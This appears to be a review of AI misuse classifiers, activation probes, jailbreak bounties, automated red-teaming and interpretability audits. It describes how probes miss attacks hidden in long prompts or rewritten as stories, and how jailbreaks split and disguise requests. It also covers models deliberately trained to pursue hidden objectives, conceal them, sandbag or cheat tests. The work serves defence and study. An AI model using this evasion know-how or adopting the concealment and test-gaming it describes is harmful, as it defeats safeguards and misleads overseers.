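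The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report is about a third lower than the 0.073% for their own build of the last-generation design, which is the like-for-like comparison. They contrast it with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its first system a year earlier, a more than sevenfold difference. The production system refuses about 140 more exchanges per million than the cascade it replaced. As with the exchange classifier, some of these differences may come from differences in traffic.

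The reduction in compute is much larger and depends less on the traffic. It also didn't make the system less robust, since hired attackers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the production system than in the other three.

### Attacks hidden in very long prompts

Google DeepMind's team faced a different problem, long prompts, when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* use activations from only the user's prompt, taken at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the team trained most of them on short prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a harmful request in the ordinary code of several software projects.

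A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt, so a short harmful request has little effect on the average when the prompt is long. Suppose that 20 harmful tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful tokens.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this but causes many false alarms. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high by accident, about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would contain at least one such token.

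The team chose a compromise design. A small network transforms each activation, and the probe averages the results within every window of ten consecutive tokens, using learned weights that favour the most informative tokens. The highest window average becomes the prompt's score. The rest of the prompt therefore can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single odd token has less influence.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
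|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a written prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The selected probe was not trained on any long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts had only slightly lower overall error and cost 22 times as much to train. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to search for new designs, and it found one that performed about as well as their own.

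The selected probe had more trouble with disguised attacks than with long inputs. It missed twice as many attacks as Flash did when Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each one as part of a story (last column of the table). It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, compared with 14% for Flash. The team warns that its methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

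To choose a threshold, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as serious as a missed attack. With this weighting, the selected probe had an error of 2.6% and Flash had 2.0%, but Flash costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. A cascade combining the two used the probe's decision when its score was clearly high or low, and sent the remaining prompts, about 8%, to Flash. The uncertainty ranges were wide, so the cascade's advantage over Flash alone is uncertain. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't refuse one without the classifier.

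### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

An AI agent may work for hours and take hundreds of harmless actions before its user asks for something dangerous. A probe can't learn where the harm began from a single label for the whole session, but intervening requires that information.

Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on labelled chunks of conversation. A language model split 52,387 conversations into separate requests, actions and explanations, then labelled each chunk by answering a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy. It left a chunk unlabelled if the answers conflicted, and produced about a million labels in total. Because a harmless opening has its own label, the probe doesn't have to infer from the whole conversation that the opening was harmless.

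The Iris Cyber Probe reads one layer of Beam. A small network reduces the layer's 5,120 numbers to 64, and a recurrent network uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers at every token. Earlier messages can affect the probe's score through this memory. The probe has about 350,000 weights. It kept improving as its training data grew to a million labelled chunks, whereas Anthropic's linear probe did not improve when trained on more than a quarter of its available data.

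The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large Chinese model prompted to act as a classifier, detected 72.7%. With a stricter limit of 1%, the probe detected 65.0% and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%.

The probe's advantage almost disappears when the task is to detect whether a conversation contains any misuse. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. The probe is therefore better mainly at locating the harm within a conversation. Even the comparison on locating harm favours the probe, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same procedure, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. The test also left out chunks that the labelling procedure could not classify,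 which are probably among the hardest.

The probe raised its first alert during the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful conversations. It alerted earlier in 279, later in 795, and never in 168. A late alert can still limit the damage, but an alert that comes even one chunk late may not stop an agent from deleting files or sending stolen data.

The probe's false alarm rate varied widely with the kind of traffic. At the same 5% setting, it flagged 6.9% of harmless conversations from real deployments and 2.5% of those from the team's own simulations. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a public collection, some a million tokens long, it flagged 0.56%. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though it classified whole sessions instead of scoring every token.

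Short, isolated requests also differed from the probe's training data, which consisted of long agent sessions. On requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, the probe detected 78.7% of harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 detected 75.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones. When few false alarms were allowed, all three language models in the comparison did better than the probe. Within long simulated sessions, every detector became less accurate as the earlier text grew longer, but the probe remained the most accurate.

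Other companies have built similar monitors. OpenAI described its approach in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (Makelov and colleagues, November 2026). According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI's probe transforms each activation with a small network, combines earlier tokens in a weighted average with a decay, and is trained on one label per turn. OpenAI also uses probes as the first layer of monitoring for its own agents (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, OpenAI, 2026).

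Goodfire's October 2026 report on production cyber monitors for Kimi K3 covers how to build probes into the software that runs the model, but Goodfire did not release that software. Reflection AI has published instructions for adding its probe to two open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang.

Alfano and colleagues also trained a probe with the kind of attention that Google and OpenAI use. It found 88.4% of harmful chunks and flagged 16.7% of harmless ones, compared with 10.8% for the recurrent probe. Because the team used its own data and labels, this compares designs and doesn't measure how well Google's and OpenAI's probes work.

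### Dangerous topics and dangerous requests

A probe's score depends heavily on which harmless examples it has to distinguish from harmful ones. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) for small probes on Llama 3.1 8B of 99% on one benchmark but only 83% and 84% on two others. If the harmful examples are about malware and the harmless ones are about cooking, a probe can score very well just by detecting the topic.

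Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* with 450 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but only one asked for something harmful. For example, one might ask for help spreading a malicious program, and the other for help analysing it after an attack on the user's employer.

Schwarz built probes for five open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. Each probe used the difference between the model's average activation for 100 harmful requests and for 100 ordinary ones. Schwarz set the threshold low enough to catch about 95% of harmful requests in a separate sample. The AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs.

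The probes' decisions were worse than those figures suggest. They caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. The same thresholds had blocked at most 1.2% of a standard set of 250 harmless prompts, so the usual test had not revealed this problem.

The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but this doesn't help much when the same threshold applies to every request. Suppose a harmful malware request scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 8, while a harmful fraud request scores 6 and its harmless partner scores 5. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the harmless malware request. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was between 23% and 33%.

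By contrast, more flexible probes trained on the same 200 examples blocked no more than 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

Training the probes on matched pairs largely solved the problem. Schwarz did this for three of the models, and the probes' AUROC on pairs they had not seen was between 0.980 and 0.995. The activations therefore contained information that separated the two kinds of request, but the probes trained on broad data had not learned to use it.

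That information may not amount to an understanding of context. Classifiers that used only the text of the requests did even worse after broad training, with an AUROC of at most 0.567 on the matched pairs, but they also recovered when trained on matched pairs. For the three models Schwarz checked, adding activations to a text-only classifier did not measurably improve it. Language models wrote the requests, so the harmful ones may share patterns of wording that both kinds of classifier learned to recognise.

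Schwarz's probes are much cruder than the ones companies use, so the blocking rates don't apply to production systems. Google trained its probes on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. In the short-prompt test, its selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of such questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%. A probe trained on suitable examples can evidently make fewer of these errors than a language model.

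The criticism does affect how to read a low overall refusal rate, because refusals may be concentrated on certain kinds of questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 of a million exchanges are legitimate questions about hazardous chemistry or biology, and that 250 of the production system's 500 refusals fall on them. Those questions would be refused 5% of the time, a hundred times the average rate. Anthropic found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its other classifiers did, so such a concentration is plausible, and the published average can't rule it out.

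Training also can't supply facts that are missing from the conversation. If two people send the same request to break into a network, and only one has the owner's permission, the model's activations are identical. No probe can tell the two apart without outside information, such as OpenAI's vetting of security researchers.

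## How hard are the classifiers to defeat?

Nobody can list every possible jailbreak, so companies measure a classifier's strength by paying people to attack it and counting how often they succeed. The result depends on who attacks, how long they keep trying and what counts as success.

### What counts as a successful jailbreak

In Anthropic's recent tests, attackers receive eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and look for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them. Cunningham and colleagues grade the answers in four steps:

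1. A model without safeguards answers each question.
2. Language models turn these answers into a rubric for each question, which lists the key information a detailed answer contains.
3. Language models check the jailbroken answer against the rubric and count the items it satisfies.
4. The jailbreak succeeds on that question if its score is at least half the unguarded model's.

If the unguarded model satisfies 16 items, for example, a jailbroken answer needs eight to count as a success. This threshold excludes vague or garbled answers, which would be of little use to an attacker. But the halfway mark is arbitrary. An answer with half the items might lack an essential step, or an expert might be able to fill in the gaps.

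A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that succeeds on at least six of the eight questions. The paper uses "universal jailbreak" less consistently. The usual definition requires success on most of the questions, so it would include every high-risk vulnerability, but in its results the paper counts only attacks that succeed on all eight. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest system, so Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for it is true only under the stricter definition.

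### The first bounties

The prototype that Sharma and colleagues built withstood thousands of hours of attacks. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it would naturally have stopped many attacks.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version, which protected a demonstration copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, reports that 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak and another used one that was borderline universal. The other two passed without a universal jailbreak, which took more work because they needed different jailbreaks for different levels.

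Anthropic then offered rewards for universal jailbreaks of an updated version it had not yet deployed (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). It also let American and British government testers attack its classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that they found universal jailbreaks, and that one discovery led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw.

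### Four systems compared

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published red-teaming results for the four systems whose costs and refusal rates they had compared:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval (separate calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
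| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production system: probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The last column is an exact Poisson calculation from the paper's counts and does not appear in the paper. It assumes that attackers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate. If the production system had 28.1 vulnerabilities per million queries, attackers would find an average of 5.6 in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none only 2.5% of the time. The interval's upper limit is therefore 28.1 per million.

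All four intervals overlap, so the counts alone do not establish the ranking. If attackers had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the cascade, they would have found 1.7 on average in the production system's 198,000 queries. They found one, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison of the counts is useful. If the oldest and newest systems were equally hard to defeat, a result at least this favourable to the newest would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same comparison between them and the oldest gives about 4.5%. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to defeat than the oldest, but it doesn't show which of them is best.

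The calculations also don't account for differences in difficulty among the four tests. The systems protected different Claude models. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. It raised the top prize to $35,000 but paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Practice should have made the attackers better, while the lower rewards may have discouraged them from submitting partial successes.

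Even the number of queries depends on a judgement. Some people seemed to be using their free access for things other than jailbreaking, so the team counted queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%.

Discovery times don't give a clear ranking either. Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to develop. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours. Nobody found an attack that got all eight answers in the bounties for the two newest systems. The cascade's high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find. Attackers spent roughly 1,736 hours in total on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

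A footnote in the paper reports that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's zero therefore reflected who took part, and the same could be true of the production system's zero.

### Capability loss

An attacker who gets past a classifier may still get inaccurate answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The model's accuracy was 74.2% without a jailbreak, 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second.

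The test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first jailbreak removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

Both jailbreaks split up the request and disguised the answer, so the model had to reassemble the question, solve it and write in an unnatural form, all in the same response. The paper doesn't isolate the cause of the loss, but the disguise probably interferes with the model's written reasoning, which leads to more mistakes on problems with several steps. Some disguises change the text much more than others, which would explain why the loss varies.

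A classifier can therefore reduce the harm even from attacks it fails to stop, because it forces attackers to use disguises that make the model's answers worse. This hinders non-experts most, since they need reliable answers. But it isn't a dependable defence. Anthropic considers the variation worrying because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability. Even a jailbreak that halves a very capable model's ability may leave enough to do harm.

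### The price of a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked how long its experts take to defeat safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of its tests. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase.

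Making a jailbreak take 40 times as long is a large improvement, but from a very low base. If it used to take ten minutes, it would now take less than seven hours, or one working day for an expert. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, though the level of protection varied between companies.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI estimated how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The group first sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, using a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. Its estimate assumes the attacker has the same toolkit.

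| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks alone, $58 for every domain tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

All four models came from major companies and were available in July 2026, so the difference comes mostly from how much protection each company had built. FAR.AI says that defences exist for every weakness it found and that other developers already use them.

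The $14,000 figure is an estimate of the least an attacker with little skill would have to spend using this toolkit. FAR.AI found that an expert who learned from successful attacks could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. A better toolkit could also lower the price without any change to the model.

### When AI does the attacking

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared its results with those of people who took part in bounties on Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Both tried to get answers to the same eight questions from three generations of production classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. The system found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the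 bounties took weeks to months.

Anthropic both built the system and judged the results. It had some reason to judge generously, because Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February it set itself the goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" by January 2027. Still, the system won 23 of 24 comparisons, so the conclusion would hold even if many of those wins were judged too generously.

The company published more details in November and named the system Anvil. It runs many separate copies of Claude, which adjust their attacks based on the target's responses. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, people in one biology bounty had spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours on the eight questions. They found a high-severity jailbreak for only one question and weaker ones for three others. That bounty alone would have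 made the classifiers look much stronger than they were.

Running many copies of Anvil at once saves time, and its jailbreaks were also more severe on average than people's for the same number of requests. But when Claude sorted samples of attacks by Anvil and by people into 54 kinds of strategy, 30 were used by both, 18 only by people and 6 only by Anvil. A company that relied entirely on Anvil might therefore miss some weaknesses that people would find.

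Anvil also did well in cybersecurity, where the target has to carry out an attack in a simulated environment. Outside experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic rejected nine of these because the experts had used a less protected model for part of the work. Under this stricter standard, Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to first succeed. The standard is right for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could also use a less protected model.

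### Protection or delay?

One reading of this evidence is that classifiers provide real protection when they make attacks take more effort. Most would-be attackers have limited skill and patience, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice them. A criminal may lose the account after thousands of failures that would have no consequences in a bounty. 智东西 reports that safeguards increased the number of messages Anvil needed for a cyberattack task by up to 28 times. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages without safeguards and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them, which would give a monitoring team many more messages to detect.

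Some evidence from real use comes from classifiers for a different problem, which are designed to stop users from extracting the hidden reasoning that a model writes before its answer. As Anthropic improved these classifiers, the success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other changes during the same period, so the classifiers may not account for the whole decline.

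The same hidden-reasoning tests also support the other reading, that classifiers only delay attackers, whose tools are improving too. Anvil had to send roughly three times as many requests to defeat the newer classifiers as the older ones. But it found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because the time to a first success depends partly on luck. Still, by about 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. In this case, automation helped the attacker far more than several rounds of improvement helped the defender.

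Attackers can't simply use Claude to build their own Anvil. When Anthropic left the usual safeguards on for the attacking copies of Claude, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of the sessions, most of them at the first request. But Anvil succeeds more often when the Claude model behind it is stronger, so attackers should benefit as the models available to them improve. They could use an open-weight model, whose safeguards they can remove. AISI found in mid-2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap is similar for finding jailbreaks, attackers would have a model as good as Anvil's within about half a year. In February 2026, AISI also published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

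For skilled attackers with plenty of computing power, the second reading seems more accurate. Estimates based on hours of human work probably overstate how long a classifier will hold them off. But a delay is useful if the developer uses the time well. Anthropic can run Anvil before releasing a model, fix the problems it finds and run it again, while an outsider has to start after the release and risk being detected. The same delay may be enough to make someone with little skill and no automated tools give up.

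An expert who finds a universal jailbreak can weaken even that protection by publishing it. Until the developer blocks it, others can then use it without having to find one themselves. An attacker can also switch to a different model. In July 2026, someone who gave up on Claude Fable 5 could have found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for an estimated $58.

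## Can interpretability find a hidden flaw in a model?

A classifier looks for kinds of harm its developers have already described. In an alignment audit, auditors search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, including behaviour nobody has thought to describe. Audits are hard to evaluate because when auditors find nothing, either the model is fine or they missed something.

Researchers get around this with a blind audit, also called an auditing game. One team trains a flaw into a model. A second team, which has not been told the flaw, investigates the model and reports what it finds. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can measure how often auditors find it with different tools.

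### A planted motive

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted flaw was a motive: to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe two stages of training:

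1. The model learned from a collection of text that included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

To win, an auditor has to find the objective behind all of the model's odd behaviours, not just notice one of them, such as adding chocolate to an unlikely recipe.

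Three of the four human teams found the flaw, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in this game depended crucially on access to the training data. The synthetic documents in that data describe the flaw in full, so an auditor can find it by searching for "reward model".

Even the interpretability tools may have worked by finding the relevant training data. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. The first SAE may have been little more than a complicated tool for searching for those documents. Such a search might not work for a natural flaw, because the responsible data may be extremely rare, or there may be no specific data to find.

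### Fifty-six flawed models

A human team can't repeat an auditing game once it knows the answer, and a game with only one flaw can't show whether a tool works on other flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems by training 56 flawed models, with 14 hidden behaviours between them, for AI agents to audit. Some models flatter every user, for example, while others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions or give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

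The team used two methods to plant each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. The first trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The second trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and method of preventing confessions.

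The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any guess correct. The team ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

The test is lenient because the agent gets ten guesses and can succeed even if nine are wrong. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

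Three of the black-box tools get the model to write something other than an ordinary answer, which may reveal what it has learned to hide. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with words the agent chooses. User sampling has it write the user's next message. Text completion drops the chat format and has it continue raw text. The agent could write the prompts for these tools itself or have a helper model write many varied prompts and collect the results.

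| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching conversation-trained models, they changed the rate by less than a point. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained models.

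Much of this is due to one tool, which steers models towards honesty. The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, so the agent followed false leads. From the reported averages, the other four white-box tools must have raised the success rate by about three points overall, which is still far less than the gain from the helper-written prompts.

White-box tools helped a lot in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent discovered this in one of 16 investigations by chatting, in eight with SAEs and in 14 with activation oracles. But it also succeeded in 15 with prefilling and 15 with text completion, each used with a helper. No white-box tool helped with the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers, but user sampling did, because those models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

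The tools' ranking also depends on how the team planted the behaviours. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, probably because a model trained on documents about its own flaw tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. AuditBench is therefore good evidence for black-box tools when a model has read about its own flaw, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

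### When the agent has the evidence but misses the flaw

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the tools' output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check but didn't help the agent, a problem the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the investigations that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Tools could also distract the agent. When it had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual. In half of these investigations, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviours that it normally found by chatting.

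Even an agent that looked at the right evidence could fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the model was cheating on tests. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence, such as taking a description of a model's growing enthusiasm as a sign of sycophancy.

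If the agent's skill is the problem, a better agent should narrow the gap. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models. With their first two rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and reward the better one, and used models with nothing planted in them for half of the training. The auditor learned to run controlled experiments instead of pressing models to confess. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely accused harmless models.

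The improvement carried over to AuditBench's models. But Rosu and Wang trained the auditor to question models, not to read activations, so their result doesn't show whether training would also help an agent use white-box evidence.

### Finding the motive without the training data

In May 2026, three months after AuditBench, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that exploited reward models. They tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences, could reveal its motive without the training data. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that contained none of the Oxford documents. For the auditor, they used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model had no knowledge of the published game.

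In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without the training data found the motive 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show an odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA explanations of the answer and found one that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

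This is at least a fourfold improvement, but from a very low base. If each investigation independently had a 13% chance of success, five investigations would include at least one success about half the time. The auditor would still have to work out which of the five reports was right.

The NLA's training text left out the Oxford documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them. This is a fair test, because a developer could do the same with any model it wanted to audit. However, the invented paper gave the model a description of its own motive that the NLA could repeat, and a natural flaw may not come with one.

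The researchers also had a good idea of which layer to use. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network included individual biases but not the idea of exploiting reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

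In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced this problem by giving an NLA activations from 28 layers at once. They tested it on models trained to hide a secret word, including six whose word was easier to read in an early layer than in the layer normally used. In these six models, the new NLA named the word more often than the standard one did, and it did about as well or better on most other tests.

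Training data remained very useful when agents had access to it. Agents that could search only the pre-training data, which contained the Oxford documents, did well without NLAs, and adding NLAs didn't help them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause. NLAs did help these agents.

### Why the two experiments disagree

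The results differ partly because the two experiments used different tools. AuditBench didn't test NLAs, and SAEs contributed little in either experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with conversation, SAEs and data search, so their result doesn't show whether NLAs would beat AuditBench's helper-written prompts.

The difference in tasks probably matters more. AuditBench's agent had to identify a behaviour, which should appear in the model's answers if the agent sends enough varied prompts. The agent with NLAs had to find a motive, which the model may never write down. White-box access also had no clear advantage on the part of the May experiment most like AuditBench, since NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

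Black-box tools may still miss some behaviours. In a 2025 game, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests).

The value of white-box evidence also depends on how capable the auditor is. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. A capable auditor may therefore not need a white-box tool to find information that is already in the text. Being better at reading the text would help less in finding a motive that left no trace there.

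NLAs may be particularly weak at explaining why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several white-box methods, including NLAs, were no more useful than a transcript for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. After the first 100 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing's own NLAs got no better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, although they continued to improve on some other tests.

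### Comparing a model before and after finetuning

A developer auditing its own model usually has the version from before finetuning. If finetuning introduced the flaw, the difference between the two versions should contain some sign of it.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied planted backdoors, emergent misalignment (in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely) and subliminal learning (in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output). They used the comparison to identify neurons behind the trained behaviours and to build auditing methods that find a behaviour from the weights. They also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so descriptions of the original neurons should still be useful to auditors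 after finetuning.

NLAs can also describe such differences. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of finetuned copies and had existing NLAs describe the result. This revealed the secret word in most of the models finetuned to hide one. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the model didn't need to write anything. For emergent misalignment, the method beat a black-box baseline but did worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

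*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses only the finetuned model's activations. It reports that NLAs trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in the finetuned copies. Simple copying from nearby text, a common worry about such methods, can't explain this result, because the finetuning taught the models never to say the word. But it also taught them to give hints, and an NLA might sometimes guess the word from those.

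These successes may depend on how narrow the finetuning was. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations before and after finetuning, using the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the finetuning. When they steered the model with the difference, it wrote text resembling its finetuning data. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the finetuning data mostly removed these traces, so a flaw that developed during broad, varied training may be much harder for auditors to detect.

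### Three flaws that nobody planted

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate strange behaviour that had arisen in ordinary training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three cases, some with much more evidence than others.

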